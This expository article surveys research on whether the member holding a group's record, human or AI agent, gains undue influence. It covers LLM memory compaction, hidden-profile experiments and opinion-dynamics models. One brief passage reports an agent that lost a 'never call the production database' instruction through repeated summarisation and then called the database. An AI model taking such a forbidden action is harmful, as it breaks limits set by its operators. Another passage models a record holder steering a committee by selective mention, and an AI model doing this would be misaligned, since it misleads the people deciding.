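# Memory, Records and Influence in Group Deliberation: Does the Member Who Holds the Record Steer the Decision?

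## What it means to hold a group's record

Groups that decide by discussion, such as committees, juries and lately teams of AI agents, usually leave some record of what their members said, and often only one member has it. For example, a committee of four must choose a contractor to replace a school's roof. It met for ninety minutes last week and meets again today to decide. Ana has the transcript on her laptop, while the other three members have only their memories. When somebody asks whether the cheapest bidder offered a warranty, the others look to Ana for the answer.

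Here, *record* means any stored trace of a discussion or its evidence, such as a transcript, notes, minutes, a summary, or an AI agent's memory files. The *record holder* is the only member who can read or write it, or the one who can do so more than the others. The question is whether Ana steers the choice of contractor more than the evidence in her transcript warrants, how she does so, and which ways of keeping the record would prevent it. The question is the same when the member with the transcript is an AI model, or when all four members are. Researchers have seldom tested this directly by giving the same record to different members of otherwise identical groups and comparing the decisions, so most of the evidence comes from related experiments.

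### How a language-model agent remembers

People forget gradually and cannot say afterwards what they forgot, whereas an agent built on a large language model loses information at definite moments, under rules that someone chose.

The model carries nothing over from one request to the next except the text that the surrounding software supplies. That text is the context window. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, compares it to working memory. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Claude Fable 5.2, one of Anthropic's current models, can take in a million tokens, and the transcript of Ana's meeting would need perhaps twenty thousand. But an agent that works for days fills even a large window, and according to the documentation, recall gets worse as the window fills, well before it overflows.

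When space runs short, the usual remedy is compaction. A model summarises the conversation so far, and the agent continues from the summary and no longer sees the original turns. The coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI both have a command for this. *REMORY* (2026) describes the length of the agent's input as a sawtooth, because it grows as the agent works, drops at compaction and grows again.

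*Context engineering*, a tutorial from Anthropic (Isabella He, 2026), describes one such drop. An agent read eight review documents on organisms used in ageing research, about 41,000 tokens each. On its fourth turn, a summary of 2,783 tokens replaced everything that came before. A search of the summary for six details found all three facts central to the task, such as the lifespan of a roundworm, but none of the three figures from appendix tables. Those figures were chosen because they were likely to be lost, and six probes in one run are weak evidence of how often such losses happen. The agent then ran two keyword searches and wrote its final comparison without opening any of the documents again.

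Losses also compound when a record is summarized repeatedly. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), a survey of the field, describes "summarization drift", in which each pass drops a few more rare details. In Du's example, an agent is told on the first day never to call a production database directly. The instruction survives one round of summary but is gone by the third, and the agent then calls the database.

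The alternative is to keep notes outside the window. Anthropic offers a memory tool with which Claude can create, read, edit and delete files that outlast the conversation. This is *persistent memory*, information an agent stores outside its current conversation and can read in later ones. Stored notes have no effect until they are brought back into the window, which is called retrieval. Retrieval often works by looking for passages that resemble the question. But Du points out that a user who asks why something crashed needs the crash log from two sessions ago, which may look nothing like the question. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) identifies retrieval as the bottleneck, since an unlimited store is of little use to an agent that can read only a few thousand tokens of it. The same paper notes that any mistake a model makes while summarising is stored permanently. If the store contains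 only the summary, nobody can go back to the original wording.

Du writes the whole cycle as two equations:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta\big(x_t,\; R(M_t, x_t),\; g_t\big), \qquad M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

At step $t$ the agent receives an input $x_t$, uses the retrieval function $R$ to read the relevant part of its memory $M_t$, and chooses an action $a_t$ in view of its goals $g_t$. The function $U$ then rewrites the memory using $x_t$, $a_t$, the environment's response $o_t$ and any reward $r_t$. The agent's actions therefore affect its memory, which affects its later actions, so one bad entry can mislead it for many steps.

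$U$ includes the *memory policy*, the rule for which parts of a discussion stay in the record. A developer can hard-code the policy ("summarise every ten turns"), leave it to the model's judgment, or train the model to choose well. Du suspects that who decides what to keep matters more than any other design choice, and finds that few people discuss it.

### Reading, writing and being believed

Having "the record" can give Ana three different powers, and they need not come together.

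The simplest advantage of holding a group's record is being able to read what the others cannot. Ana can look up the warranty. She can also decide which passages to bring up and when, and since nobody else has the text, nobody will notice what she leaves out. An agent is in the same position if only it can search the group's memory store. Giving every member a copy removes this advantage at once, at least if they read it.

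Giving every member a copy of the record doesn't remove the power to choose what goes in it. Suppose there is no transcript, only the minutes Ana wrote last week. All four members have the same page, but she decided what would be on it. With AI agents, this power may belong to someone outside the discussion. The tutorial explains that Anthropic's compaction feature lets a developer replace the standard summarising instruction. For the ageing-research agent, it suggests an instruction to preserve every lifespan figure and effect size. The company's example for programmers asks for code snippets, variable names and technical decisions, so the resulting summary would probably omit a colleague's worry about the budget.

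Holding the record can also make a person more readily believed. The others may defer to Ana on points that the transcript does not settle, or when she is paraphrasing from memory with the laptop shut. Experiments on language models show that the apparent source of a message can matter apart from its content. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) gave three small open-weight models messages from supposed peers. Identical text influenced a model differently when the prompt attributed it to that model instead of another agent. A stated track record of being right moved the models' preferences more than professional status did. These cues are not the same as having a transcript, so applying the findings to Ana is an inference, but a natural one, because whoever has the transcript looks likely to turn out to be right.

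A further reason applies to people. A fact that only one member knows is awkward to bring up, because no one else can confirm it. *Information Sharing and Cognitive Centrality* (Abele, Stasser and Vaughan-Parsons, 2005) cites a 1996 experiment by Parks and Cowlin in which members mentioned such facts more readily when the group had its databases at hand to check them. If only Ana can check, she can offer proof of her facts, while the other members have to hedge theirs.

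### Measuring influence

The simplest measure compares what a member wanted before the discussion with what the group decided. Abele and colleagues used it on 25 groups of business executives at a leadership course. Each executive ranked four candidates for president of a company division, then met with three to five others to agree on a ranking. A member scored 10 if the group's ranking matched the member's own exactly and 0 if it was the exact reverse. The average score was 7.5.

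A member can match the group without having influenced anyone. Group rankings tended to be closer than individual ones to a ranking by outside experts, averaging 8.38 for closeness on the same ten-point scale, against 7.31 for individuals. Anyone who started near the experts' answer would therefore look influential, even if they had said nothing. So the researchers also scored each member's closeness to the experts and held it constant when they tested whether cognitive centrality, the extent to which other members hold the same information, made members influential. They also measured how much each person talked, which other studies have used as a stand-in for influence. It had almost no correlation with the match score (−0.01), so at least one of the two is a poor measure of influence.

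A second approach is to watch the other members change their minds. This needs a control, because people and models both revise their answers when given another chance to think. Batra and colleagues built one for multi-agent debate, in which several language-model agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise over rounds. In the control, the same agents went through the same rounds with their peers' answers deleted, so the difference between the two conditions measures the peers' effect. For cases where an agent switched answers, the researchers also forced it to answer before it had written any reasoning. For the model Qwen3.5-9B, this early answer matched the eventual new one in 65.4% of switches in debate, but in only 22.3% of switches in the control. In debate, then, the agent's new answer could often be identified after it had read its peers' answers but before it had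 written its argument.

Counting switches misses nudges. For an agent that had answered $X$ and then read a peer who answered $Y$, the same study computes

$$m = \log p(Y) - \log p(X)$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives each answer. A rise in $m$ registers a peer's pull even if the agent sticks with $X$. The nearest equivalent for a human committee would be to ask members how sure they are before and after Ana speaks.

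Software also lets researchers hold the same meeting again without one of its members, which no committee can do. Member $i$'s leave-one-out contribution is $V(N) - V(N \setminus \{i\})$, the group's average score with all members present minus its average score without $i$. The score can be the group's success at the task. To study influence, one would instead score how often the group chooses the option that member $i$ first preferred.

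In *Agents that Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict how a group would perform without a member, then compared the predictions with real reruns. On PlanCraft, a planning benchmark based on Minecraft, the two disagreed in 30 to 52% of cases, mostly because the models predicted success where the reduced group failed. This is some reason to distrust people's judgments, after a meeting, about how the group would have done without a particular member.

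Lu and colleagues studied groups where one agent handed out the work and assembled the answer. Removing agents one at a time made importance look concentrated in a few of them, but importance looked more even when every role stayed in place and only the model filling it was swapped. On an evenness scale where 1 means that all agents count equally, removal gave 0.58 and swapping gave 0.93. Removing an agent had also removed its job. The same problem applies to Ana. If she is removed, the transcript goes with her, so a worse decision could be due to the loss of either. Separating the two effects takes more reruns, one with Ana but no transcript and one in which her colleague Ben holds the transcript. If the influence moves to Ben in the second rerun, it came with the record.

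### When influence is outsized

If the reruns show that the committee follows Ana when she has the transcript, that is not a fault in itself. She may have found the passage where a referee said two of the cheapest bidder's roofs had leaked, in which case the other three should change their minds. A rule giving all four members equal influence would then waste the committee's best evidence.

Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, make the point with a weighted average. They model the final belief of a group of language-model agents as

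$$b = \sum_j \pi_j s_j$$

where $s_j$ lists the probabilities that member $j$ gave to the options before discussion, and the weights $\pi_j$ sum to one. In this model a member's influence is simply $\pi_j$. Unequal weights beat a fixed average when they shift enough weight to the members who are more accurate on the question at hand to make up for the variety of opinion the group loses. The catch is that members cannot see one another's accuracy. They go by signs of it, and in these experiments the main sign was confidence relative to the others, which helps only if confident agents are more often right. Possession of the record could plausibly work as another such sign. It often does go with better information, which is why trusting it is reasonable and also why the trust can overshoot.

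A member has *outsized influence* when they affect the group's conclusion more than the quality of their evidence warrants. If Ana's transcript bears only on the warranty but she also ends up settling the price and the schedule, her influence is outsized, even if the committee happens to pick the best contractor. Applying this definition requires a standard for what the evidence warrants, which a real committee hardly ever has.

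### Hidden profiles

Psychologists get around this by writing the evidence themselves. In a *hidden-profile* task, the *shared information*, which all members know before the discussion, favours a wrong option. The right one appears only when members pool their *private information*, the facts that one member alone knows. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, ran the study from which this line of work descends. Students at Miami University met in groups of four to choose the best of three invented candidates for student body president. There were sixteen facts about each candidate, which an earlier sample of students had rated as positive, neutral or negative, and Candidate A had the most positives. Some groups received everything. In others each member read only ten facts per candidate, and in one version the experimenters divided them like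 this:

| Facts (positive / neutral / negative) | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full profile | 8 / 4 / 4 | 4 / 8 / 4 | 4 / 8 / 4 |
| What each member read | 2 / 4 / 4 | 4 / 5 / 1 | 1 / 8 / 1 |

Each of the four members saw all of A's faults but only a quarter of A's merits, a different quarter for each member, while B looked excellent. Together they had the full profile, and the instructions had warned them that their colleagues might know things they did not. Another version of the task gave some members reason to favor B and others C, in the hope that disagreement would bring out more of the facts.

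When everyone had all the information, 67% of individuals preferred A before discussion and 83% of groups chose it. When the information was divided among members, the figures were 23% and 18%. Disagreement did not help groups choose A. In the version shown in the table, discussion raised individual support for B from 61% to 75%. Seven of the 38 groups with divided information chose A, but each had at least two members who favoured A from the start, so even these groups probably did not find A by pooling what they knew.

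Stasser and Titus attribute the failure to what members say. A fact that four people know has four chances of coming up, and people tend to bring up facts that favour the candidate they already like. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, list two further causes from the literature: members have too much to remember, and they remember best what supports their first choice. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had groups of three work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. Discussion focused on shared facts, but only the amount of private information discussed affected the quality of the decision. Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, have since used the design to test groups of language-model agents.

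Nobody in the 1985 study held a record. The experimenters collected the candidate descriptions before the discussion, so all four members argued from memory. If one member had been allowed to keep her sheet, she could have quoted A's two private merits exactly, but she could have quoted A's four faults and B's four merits with the same authority, and most of the sheet would have favored B. A transcript of an earlier meeting might be no better, since a group that talks mainly about what everyone already knows will produce a transcript that mostly repeats it.

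## Formal models of why a record could give influence

The best-known models of group discussion have no term for a record, but a record changes their inputs, such as how many members know a fact or how far each member moves when the others disagree. So one can work out by hand what each model predicts for a committee in which only one member, Ana, has the transcript.

### Knowing what the others know

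Much of what a transcript tells Ana is something a colleague also knows, and this overlap may itself give her influence. Kameda, Ohtsubo and Takezawa (1997), in *Centrality in Sociocognitive Networks and Social Influence*, pictured a group as a network in which the link between two members is the amount of information they share before they meet. A member's cognitive centrality is the sum of their links:

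$$C_i = \sum_{j \neq i} (BB^\top)_{ij}$$

The matrix $B$ has a row for each member and a column for each fact, with a one where the member knows the fact and a zero otherwise. Multiplying $B$ by its transpose gives the number of facts each pair of members has in common.

Suppose the four committee members know three facts each about the bidders. Everyone knows facts 1 and 2. Ana's three colleagues also know one private fact each (3, 4 and 5), and Ana's private fact is 6. Any two members have two facts in common, so everyone scores 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. If Ana then gets a record of all six facts, she has three facts in common with each colleague and scores 9. Each colleague's score rises only to 7, because Ana is the only other member who knows their private fact.

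Abele and colleagues report two reasons why Ana, with her 9, should have more influence than the members with 7s. First, she can confirm more of what the others say, and they can confirm more of what she says. Second, once she has a reputation as a credible source, she risks less by mentioning something that nobody can confirm. Kameda and colleagues expected central members to have this influence whether or not they started in the majority, and their two studies supported this prediction.

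The formula does not account for whether a central member is right. Takenishi and Nakanishi (2025), in *Is accuracy in decision-making determined by cognitive centrality?*, found no clear link between centrality and accuracy when 150 people answered questions about the populations of Japanese prefectures. If this holds more widely, centrality could easily give members more influence than their accuracy justifies.

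Under this model, facts that only Ana can see add nothing to her score. If her transcript also contains the warranty, which her colleagues have forgotten, she still scores 9. A record of facts 1 and 2 alone, which is roughly what a meeting spent on common ground would produce, leaves everyone at 6. Ana gains when her record contains other people's private facts. By this account, the committee believes her about the warranty because she has been right about things they could check.

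### How often a fact comes up

Centrality describes what members know before anyone speaks. Stasser and Titus also modelled what gets said. If each member who knows a fact mentions it with probability $p$, independently of the others, then a fact that $n$ members know comes up with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

since it stays out of the discussion only if all $n$ fail to mention it. With $p = 0.3$, a private fact comes up 30% of the time and a fact known to all four members 76% of the time.

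The formula does reasonably well on at least one set of data. Abele and colleagues cite a 1989 experiment by Stasser, Taylor and Hanna in which six-person groups mentioned 21% of private facts and 70% of shared ones. With $p = 0.21$ and $n = 6$, the formula gives 76% for shared facts, a little too high.

With her record, Ana can also mention her colleagues' private facts, which raises each fact's chance of being mentioned from 30% to 51%. The committee is better informed, and Ana supplies a larger share of the information. In the table, a mention is any instance of a member bringing up a fact they know, and $p = 0.3$ throughout.

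| | Nobody has the record | Only Ana has it | Everyone has a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality of Ana / each colleague | 6 / 6 | 9 / 7 | 18 / 18 |
| Chance that a colleague's private fact comes up | 30% | 51% | 76% |
| Expected number of the four private facts that come up | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Ana's share of all mentions | 25% | 40% | 25% |

On these assumptions, the group does better with a single record holder than with no record. It does better still when everyone has a copy, which also removes Ana's extra share. However, it is generous to assume that Ana mentions every fact at the same rate, whichever bidder it favours.

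Suppose instead that Ana wants the cheapest bidder to lose. With the transcript open, she raises 60% of the facts against that bidder and none of the facts in its favour, without saying anything false. A colleague's private fact against the bidder then comes up 72% of the time, while one in favour comes up 30% of the time, the same as if she had no record.

The model does not easily explain some results. *Modeling the Sharing and Integration of Information in Group Decision Making Discussions* (Cruz, 1994) describes an experiment in which Boster, Hale and Mongeau made the task more attractive to some groups so that members would not leave the work to others. Of those groups, 60% overcame a misleading set of shared facts and chose correctly. Yet they were no more likely to discuss the facts against their first preference than groups that found the task dull and usually chose wrongly. If the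 two kinds of group discussed the same facts but decided differently, the chance of a fact coming up cannot be the whole explanation. Cruz points out that the groups may have differed in how often they repeated a fact, which the experiment did not measure, or in how much weight they gave it.

Cruz's alternative lets the mix of facts change as people talk. Let $x_t$ be the chance that the next contribution supports what members already think, which in these tasks means that it is a shared fact, and let $q$ be the proportion of shared facts in what they know. Then

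$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha\,(q - x_t), \qquad x_0 = 1$$

In the model, discussion opens with only shared facts and moves towards a fair sample at a speed set by $\alpha$, so it matters when a record stops. With $q = 0.38$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, about 78% of the first ten contributions are shared facts, so minutes covering only the start of the meeting would be much more one-sided than the members' knowledge. The evidence for the model is mixed. In Cruz's own experiment, four-person groups with 38% shared information decided more accurately than eight-person groups or groups with 67% shared information, as predicted. But longer discussions did not lead to better decisions, although they should have if private facts arrive late.

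### Who moves and who stays put

Sampling models treat a fact as having the same effect whoever says it. Models of opinion change do the reverse. They leave out the facts and track how far people move towards one another. In the version that the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen introduced in the 1990s, each member's opinion in the next round is

$$y_i(k+1) = a_i \sum_j w_{ij}\, y_j(k) + (1-a_i)\, y_i(0)$$

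The listening weights $w_{ij}$ determine how much member $i$ attends to each member $j$, including themselves, and each member's weights sum to one. Openness $a_i$ runs from 0, where a member never leaves their opening opinion $y_i(0)$, to 1, where they have no attachment to it. According to *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017), experiments on small and medium-sized groups have supported the model, while most models of opinion change lack such support.

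Suppose one committee member is absent, to keep the numbers simple. On a scale of 100, Ana's two remaining colleagues start at 80 in their support for the cheapest bidder, and Ana, who has the transcript, starts at 20. Everyone listens equally to all three. Her colleagues have an openness of 0.8, and she has an openness of 0.2. After one round, they are at 64 and she is at 28. They eventually settle at 48 and she settles at 24, so nobody supports the bidder any more. If Ana had been as open as her colleagues, they would have settled at 64 and she at 52, and the bidder would have won.

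Tian, Fontan and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical models for distributed social power perception in Friedkin-Johnsen influence networks*, describe the standard measure of influence here. A member's *social power* is the weight of their opening opinion in the average of everyone's final opinions. When all listening weights are equal, it reduces to

$$\frac{1-a_i}{\sum_j (1-a_j)}$$

For Ana this is 0.8 / 1.2, or two thirds, and for each colleague it is one sixth. Nobody in this example trusts her more than anyone else, so she dominates only because she changes her opinion less. Extra trust would have a smaller effect. If all three had an openness of 0.8 but counted Ana's opinion twice as heavily as each of the others, her social power would be 47%.

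Ana's advantage can also grow from one decision to the next. Tian and colleagues discuss "reflected appraisal", the theory that people who have had influence on one issue give their own opinions more weight on the next. Suppose each member weights their own opinion by their social power from the last decision and divides the remaining weight equally between the other two. Then Ana's social power rises from 67% at one decision to 73% at the next, although her openness has not changed.

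How people come to assign listening weights is a separate problem. Askarisichani, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Expertise and confidence explain how social influence evolves along intellective tasks*, measured these weights in 31 four-person teams that each answered 45 trivia questions. After every five questions, each person divided 100 chips among the team's members, including themselves, according to how much each had influenced their answers. People who were right more often got more chips from their teammates (a correlation of 0.35), and so did people who gave themselves more chips (0.22). The teams saw the correct answer after every question, whereas a committee choosing a roofer may wait years to find out whether it chose well, so it has less chance to learn whose opinion deserves more weight.

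A record could make its holder, Ana, less open to other members' opinions if she rereads her own first opinion and her reasons for it before each meeting, or if she can check objections against the record and finds that most of them fail. It could also make her more open by reminding her of a colleague's point that she would otherwise have forgotten.

*Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) has a version of the model in which both effects appear. Each language-model agent has a numerical belief $b$ and a running total of the evidence behind it. A message pointing to $e$ changes the belief to

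$$b' = b + \eta\,(e-b) + \rho\,(b_0-b)$$

Here $b_0$ is the agent's opening belief. The second pull, $\rho$, acts only on an agent that forgets, and keeps drawing it back to that belief. An agent with perfect memory doesn't drift back, but each new message moves it less because the message is a smaller share of its total evidence. If its opening belief counts for as much as four messages, the first message moves it a fifth of the way towards $e$, and the eleventh only a fifteenth. An agent that has accumulated more evidence should move less, so this stubbornness is legitimate as long as the agent really has the evidence.

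Stubbornness can also protect a group. In the same paper's experiments, with models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, agents without an anchor reached a confident but wrong consensus when their messages were slanted. Agents anchored to their opening beliefs moved much less. If Ana's colleagues misremember the meeting in the same direction, the committee is better off with one member who will not follow them.

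Language-model agents often start out very open to others' opinions. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) fitted the Friedkin–Johnsen model to simulated discussions and found an average openness above 0.8 for every kind of agent, though the fit was poor for Mistral Large. Extra information made some language models rely more on their own opinions and others less, so a record may not anchor every agent. If a record lowered one agent's openness to 0.2 in a group of four while the other three stayed at 0.8, that agent would have 57% of the social power.

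When a group meets repeatedly, a member could be anchored to their original opinion or to the one they held at the start of the latest meeting. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026), which applies the model to a series of linked discussions with votes, defines stubbornness as attachment to one's opinion at the start of a discussion. After their first meeting, Ana's two colleagues were at 48. If they start the second meeting from there, while Ana finds her original 20 in the transcript and returns to it, the group's average settles at 29. If everybody had the transcript and returned to their original opinions, it would settle at 40 again. A member who alone has a record of the original opinions can therefore keep pulling the others toward their own.

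These figures all leave out what Ana might find in the transcript. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) shows formally that under the Friedkin–Johnsen update, no opinion can leave the range of the opening opinions, so Ana's committee must stay between 20 and 80. But if she read out the referee's remark about the leaking roofs, everyone, including Ana, might drop to 5. For the same reason, a group in the model cannot solve a hidden profile when all its members start out against the right candidate. The model can therefore show how much influence Ana gets from not changing her opinion, but not how much she would deserve for producing new evidence.

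### Counting the same evidence twice

A record also makes repetition easy. In *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003) modelled people who fail to allow for repetition in what they hear. They called this failure persuasion bias and showed that it makes a person's influence depend on how well connected they are as well as how accurate.

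The arithmetic is easy to see without a network. Four members have each made an independent and equally good estimate of what the roof will cost, so the best group estimate gives each member a weight of 25%. Ana's estimate is also in last week's transcript, and she reads it out. Members who count it as a fifth estimate give Ana a weight of 40%. If they count it again from a summary of the transcript, her weight rises to 50%.

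Brandts, Giritligil and Weber (2015), in *An experimental study of persuasion bias and social influence in networks*, tested the network version on students in Barcelona. Each of four players received a noisy private hint about an unknown number. For sixteen rounds they stated an estimate, saw the estimates of the players they could "hear", and revised. Closer estimates earned more money. In one network, player 1 spoke to all three others but heard only player 4, while player 2 spoke only to player 3. The private hints were equally good, so each deserved 25%. Players who simply average what they hear in each round, as if all of it were new, end up giving the four hints these weights:

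| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best use of the evidence | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Predicted from persuasion bias | 38% | 7% | 19% | 36% |
| Estimated from the experiment | 36% | 7% | 22% | 34% |

Player 4 spoke to only two people, the same number as player 3, but one of them was player 1, who passed the message on to everyone. The match is impressive, although no group reached complete agreement.

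In an earlier experiment by another team, by contrast, influence seemed to depend also on how many people a player listened to. The difference matters for Ana because having the transcript is a way of having heard everybody. If influence comes from speaking, the transcript helps her only when she reads from it, but if it comes from listening, her colleagues may give her more weight simply because they know she has it. Brandts and colleagues reran the other team's network with their own procedure and again got results closer to persuasion bias. This favours the view that influence comes from speaking, but they could not explain why the other team's result was different.

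Warning people about the repetition doesn't seem to help much. Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert (2018), in *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, played 84 people a recording in which three flatmates described four applicants for a room. There was no discussion, and everyone heard every fact. Applicant C had four good points and two bad ones, and B had three of each, but the recording repeated B's good points and C's bad ones in slightly different words. People who got the facts without repetition rated C at 59 out of 100 and B at 46. With the repetitions, the ratings were 49 for C and 56 for B. Listeners who had been told in advance to ignore repetitions still put B ahead, by 60 to 52. In a second experiment, the bias persisted even when the repetitions came from the same speaker, so listeners were not just taking the repetitions for independent confirmation.

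Repetition can also make an opinion seem more popular. The University of Michigan's *Popular opinion not always so popular* reports that, in six studies with more than a thousand students, one person stating an opinion three times was on average 90% as effective as three people stating it once each.

The record holder can make this mistake too. Suppose Ana began with even odds on whether the cheapest bidder was reliable, then heard a complaint that made "unreliable" twice as likely as "reliable". She should now be 67% sure that the bidder is unreliable. She said so at the meeting, and if she later finds her remark in the transcript and counts it as a second complaint, she reaches 80%. Counting a summary that repeats the remark takes her to 89%. An AI agent whose notes kept the conclusion but not its origin could not tell that it was reading its own words. Each rereading would add to its apparent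 evidence, so the agent would also become less open to what the others say, without having learned anything.

### When a longer memory gains nothing

However, a famous result about the repeated prisoner's dilemma seems to show that a longer memory does not always help. In this game, two players choose in every round whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better in any single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that if one player reacts only to the last round, the other gains nothing by remembering the rounds before it.

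Call the forgetful player X and the other Y. Let $H_0$ be the recent history both remember and $H_1$ the older history only Y remembers. Any strategy of Y's that uses both can be averaged over the older part:

$$P(y \mid H_0) = \sum_{H_1} P(y, H_1 \mid H_0)$$

Suppose that after a round of mutual cooperation, Y always cooperates if X also cooperated in the round before that, and otherwise cooperates half the time. If X had cooperated in 60% of those earlier rounds, Y cooperates 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% of the time. A Y who remembered only the last round, and cooperated with probability 0.8 after mutual cooperation, would get the same average score against the same X, provided its other responses were averaged in the same way. This is because the scores in each round depend only on the two moves in that round, and X's move cannot depend on the older history $H_1$, so Y's longer memory affects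 X only as randomizing would.

The proof requires the same game, with the same payoffs, to be repeated indefinitely. Press and Dyson contrast it with bridge, where a player who remembers all the cards has an advantage over one who remembers only the last trick. A committee's discussion is more like bridge. The cards already played show which ones are left, and last week's meeting may show whether the bidder offered a warranty, which directly affects the right choice. Ana can also read the transcript aloud. In the proof, X never learns $H_1$, but Ana's colleagues can learn as much of the transcript as she chooses to share, and it may change their minds.

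Even in repeated games, the result only compares strategies against an opponent whose short-memory strategy is fixed. Once strategies evolve, information can matter again. *Evolutionary instability of zero-determinant strategies demonstrates that winning is not everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2013) showed that the coercive strategies Press and Dyson had discovered generally do not survive evolution, but can survive if the players using them have enough extra information to recognise one another. *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation* (2016) extended the analysis to games with many players and longer memories, where memory helps players cooperate. The original theorem would apply to Ana only if her colleagues voted on the same question every week without talking and reacted only to the last result.

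## Laboratory groups: whose information carries weight

*The Sampling of Critical, Unshared Information in Decision-Making Groups* (Stewart and Stasser, 1998) reports the laboratory experiment closest to Ana's committee. University students read a mystery and then met in groups of four to discuss who did it. Three members had each read some of the critical clues, while the fourth had read them all. Having a member with all the clues made a group more likely to identify the right suspect.

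How the informed member helped depended on whether the students thought the mystery had a provable answer. When they did, the informed member got the group to discuss the critical clues. When they thought the clues might not settle the case, having an informed member did not bring the clues into the discussion, but the group still did better. The informed member may have arrived with the right answer and added one correct vote, or the others may have given way to someone who held out. Stewart and Stasser discuss both explanations. Choosing a roofer is more like the second version of the task, because nothing in the bids proves who will do the best job. Ana might therefore sway her committee even if the others hear little of what is in the transcript.

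This does not show that the informed student's influence was outsized, because everything extra that the student knew was relevant to the case, so the group did well to listen. A test of outsized influence would need some groups in which the fourth member had extra pages of no value. The informed student also had all the clues before forming an opinion, whereas Ana sat through last week's meeting, probably made up her mind, and only then opened the transcript.

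That difference could be large. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt, in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, removed live discussion from the hidden-profile task. In their first experiment, people read partial information about some job candidates and then a written protocol of a discussion in which every fact had come out. They still hardly ever solved the hidden profiles. The researchers attributed this to people judging new facts by whether they fit an existing preference. If so, Ana may go through her transcript finding support for the bidder she already liked, and her colleagues may do the same if she hands out copies.

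### Knowing what the others know

Abele and colleagues' study of executives is a useful test of cognitive centrality because the executives chose whatever information seemed useful instead of being assigned it. Each had an hour at a computer with about 400 pieces of information on the four candidates, and the groups met the next day. The average centrality score was 654, which in a group of five would mean having about 160 facts in common with each colleague.

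With accuracy held constant, an executive one standard deviation above average in centrality (137 more links) ended up about one point closer to the group's ranking on the ten-point scale. A similar increase in accuracy, meaning closeness to the outside experts' ranking, brought an executive about 0.8 points closer. So the executives did follow the better judges among them, but they gave at least as much weight to people who had read the same files as they had. The centrality effect is about as close as this literature comes to measuring outsized influence.

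A member also benefited when the others were not central. Abele and colleagues compare the best position to that of a manager whose specialists all report to her and seldom talk to one another. A transcript of everyone's contributions puts Ana in roughly that position. The amount a member had read made no difference once the analysis included overlap. On this evidence, a long transcript gives Ana standing only if it covers things her colleagues also know.

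The executive study has a weakness, however. Someone who opened the popular files probably formed a popular opinion, and a member who starts near the others will finish near the group without having persuaded anybody. The researchers controlled for closeness to the experts but not for closeness to colleagues' first rankings. The two studies by Kameda and colleagues partly ease this concern, because central members in those studies had more influence even when they began in the minority.

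Kameda and colleagues found that central members took a larger part in the discussion, but Abele and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.03 between centrality and participation among the executives. They point out that the earlier study relied on group members' estimates of how much each person had participated, whereas their own coders counted utterances on videotape. People may remember influential colleagues as having talked more than they did.

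A fact that several people hold independently is less likely to be a mistake, which is a reason to trust people who know what you know. Takenishi and Nakanishi began from this argument, and from earlier findings that groups often regard central members as experts, but the results of their prefecture task did not support it. However, *Central and Peripheral People in a Social Representation Network*, a survey on climate change policies, found that people whose opinions were central in their group made better estimates of the group's consensus. They may have assumed that others thought as they did, which in their case was about right. Such a member can help a group find a compromise but is not much help with factual questions, such as whether a roof will leak.

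### Facts that only one member has

In the centrality model, a fact that only Ana can produce, such as the warranty, does not increase her influence. Abele and colleagues even call private information a liability in the groups they studied.

Sargis and Larson (2002), in *Information Centrality and Member Participation During Group Decision Making*, found much the same in 115 groups of three. They picked one member of each group at random and varied whether that person's information was mostly shared or private. Members with only private facts spoke less often and brought up fewer facts. They also agreed less with the group's decision, apparently because they had taken less part in making it. Holding private facts lowered participation more than holding shared facts raised it.

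But a very similar experiment from the same year points the other way. In *Holding shared versus unshared information* (Larson, Sargis and colleagues, 2002), 34 groups of three chose a drug for a particular use. Again, a randomly chosen member had either more private and fewer shared facts than the others, or the reverse. The members with more private facts were the more influential because of how they behaved during the discussion.

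Part of the conflict may come from how influence was measured. The drug study measured *perceived* influence, which can differ from actual influence. In *Consensus-building conversation leads to neural alignment*, a study of groups that discussed film clips, members who spoke more were rated more influential, with a correlation of 0.77. Yet the status that others saw in a member had almost no correlation (−0.05) with a measure of influence based on brain activity. A person who surprises the group with new facts may be remembered as influential and still lose the argument. It may also matter that some members in the study by Sargis and Larson had *only* private facts, so they had nothing to add when the others discussed what they all knew.

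In both experiments, members who held more private facts held fewer shared ones. A transcript gives Ana many of both, a combination neither experiment tested, so neither quite matches her situation.

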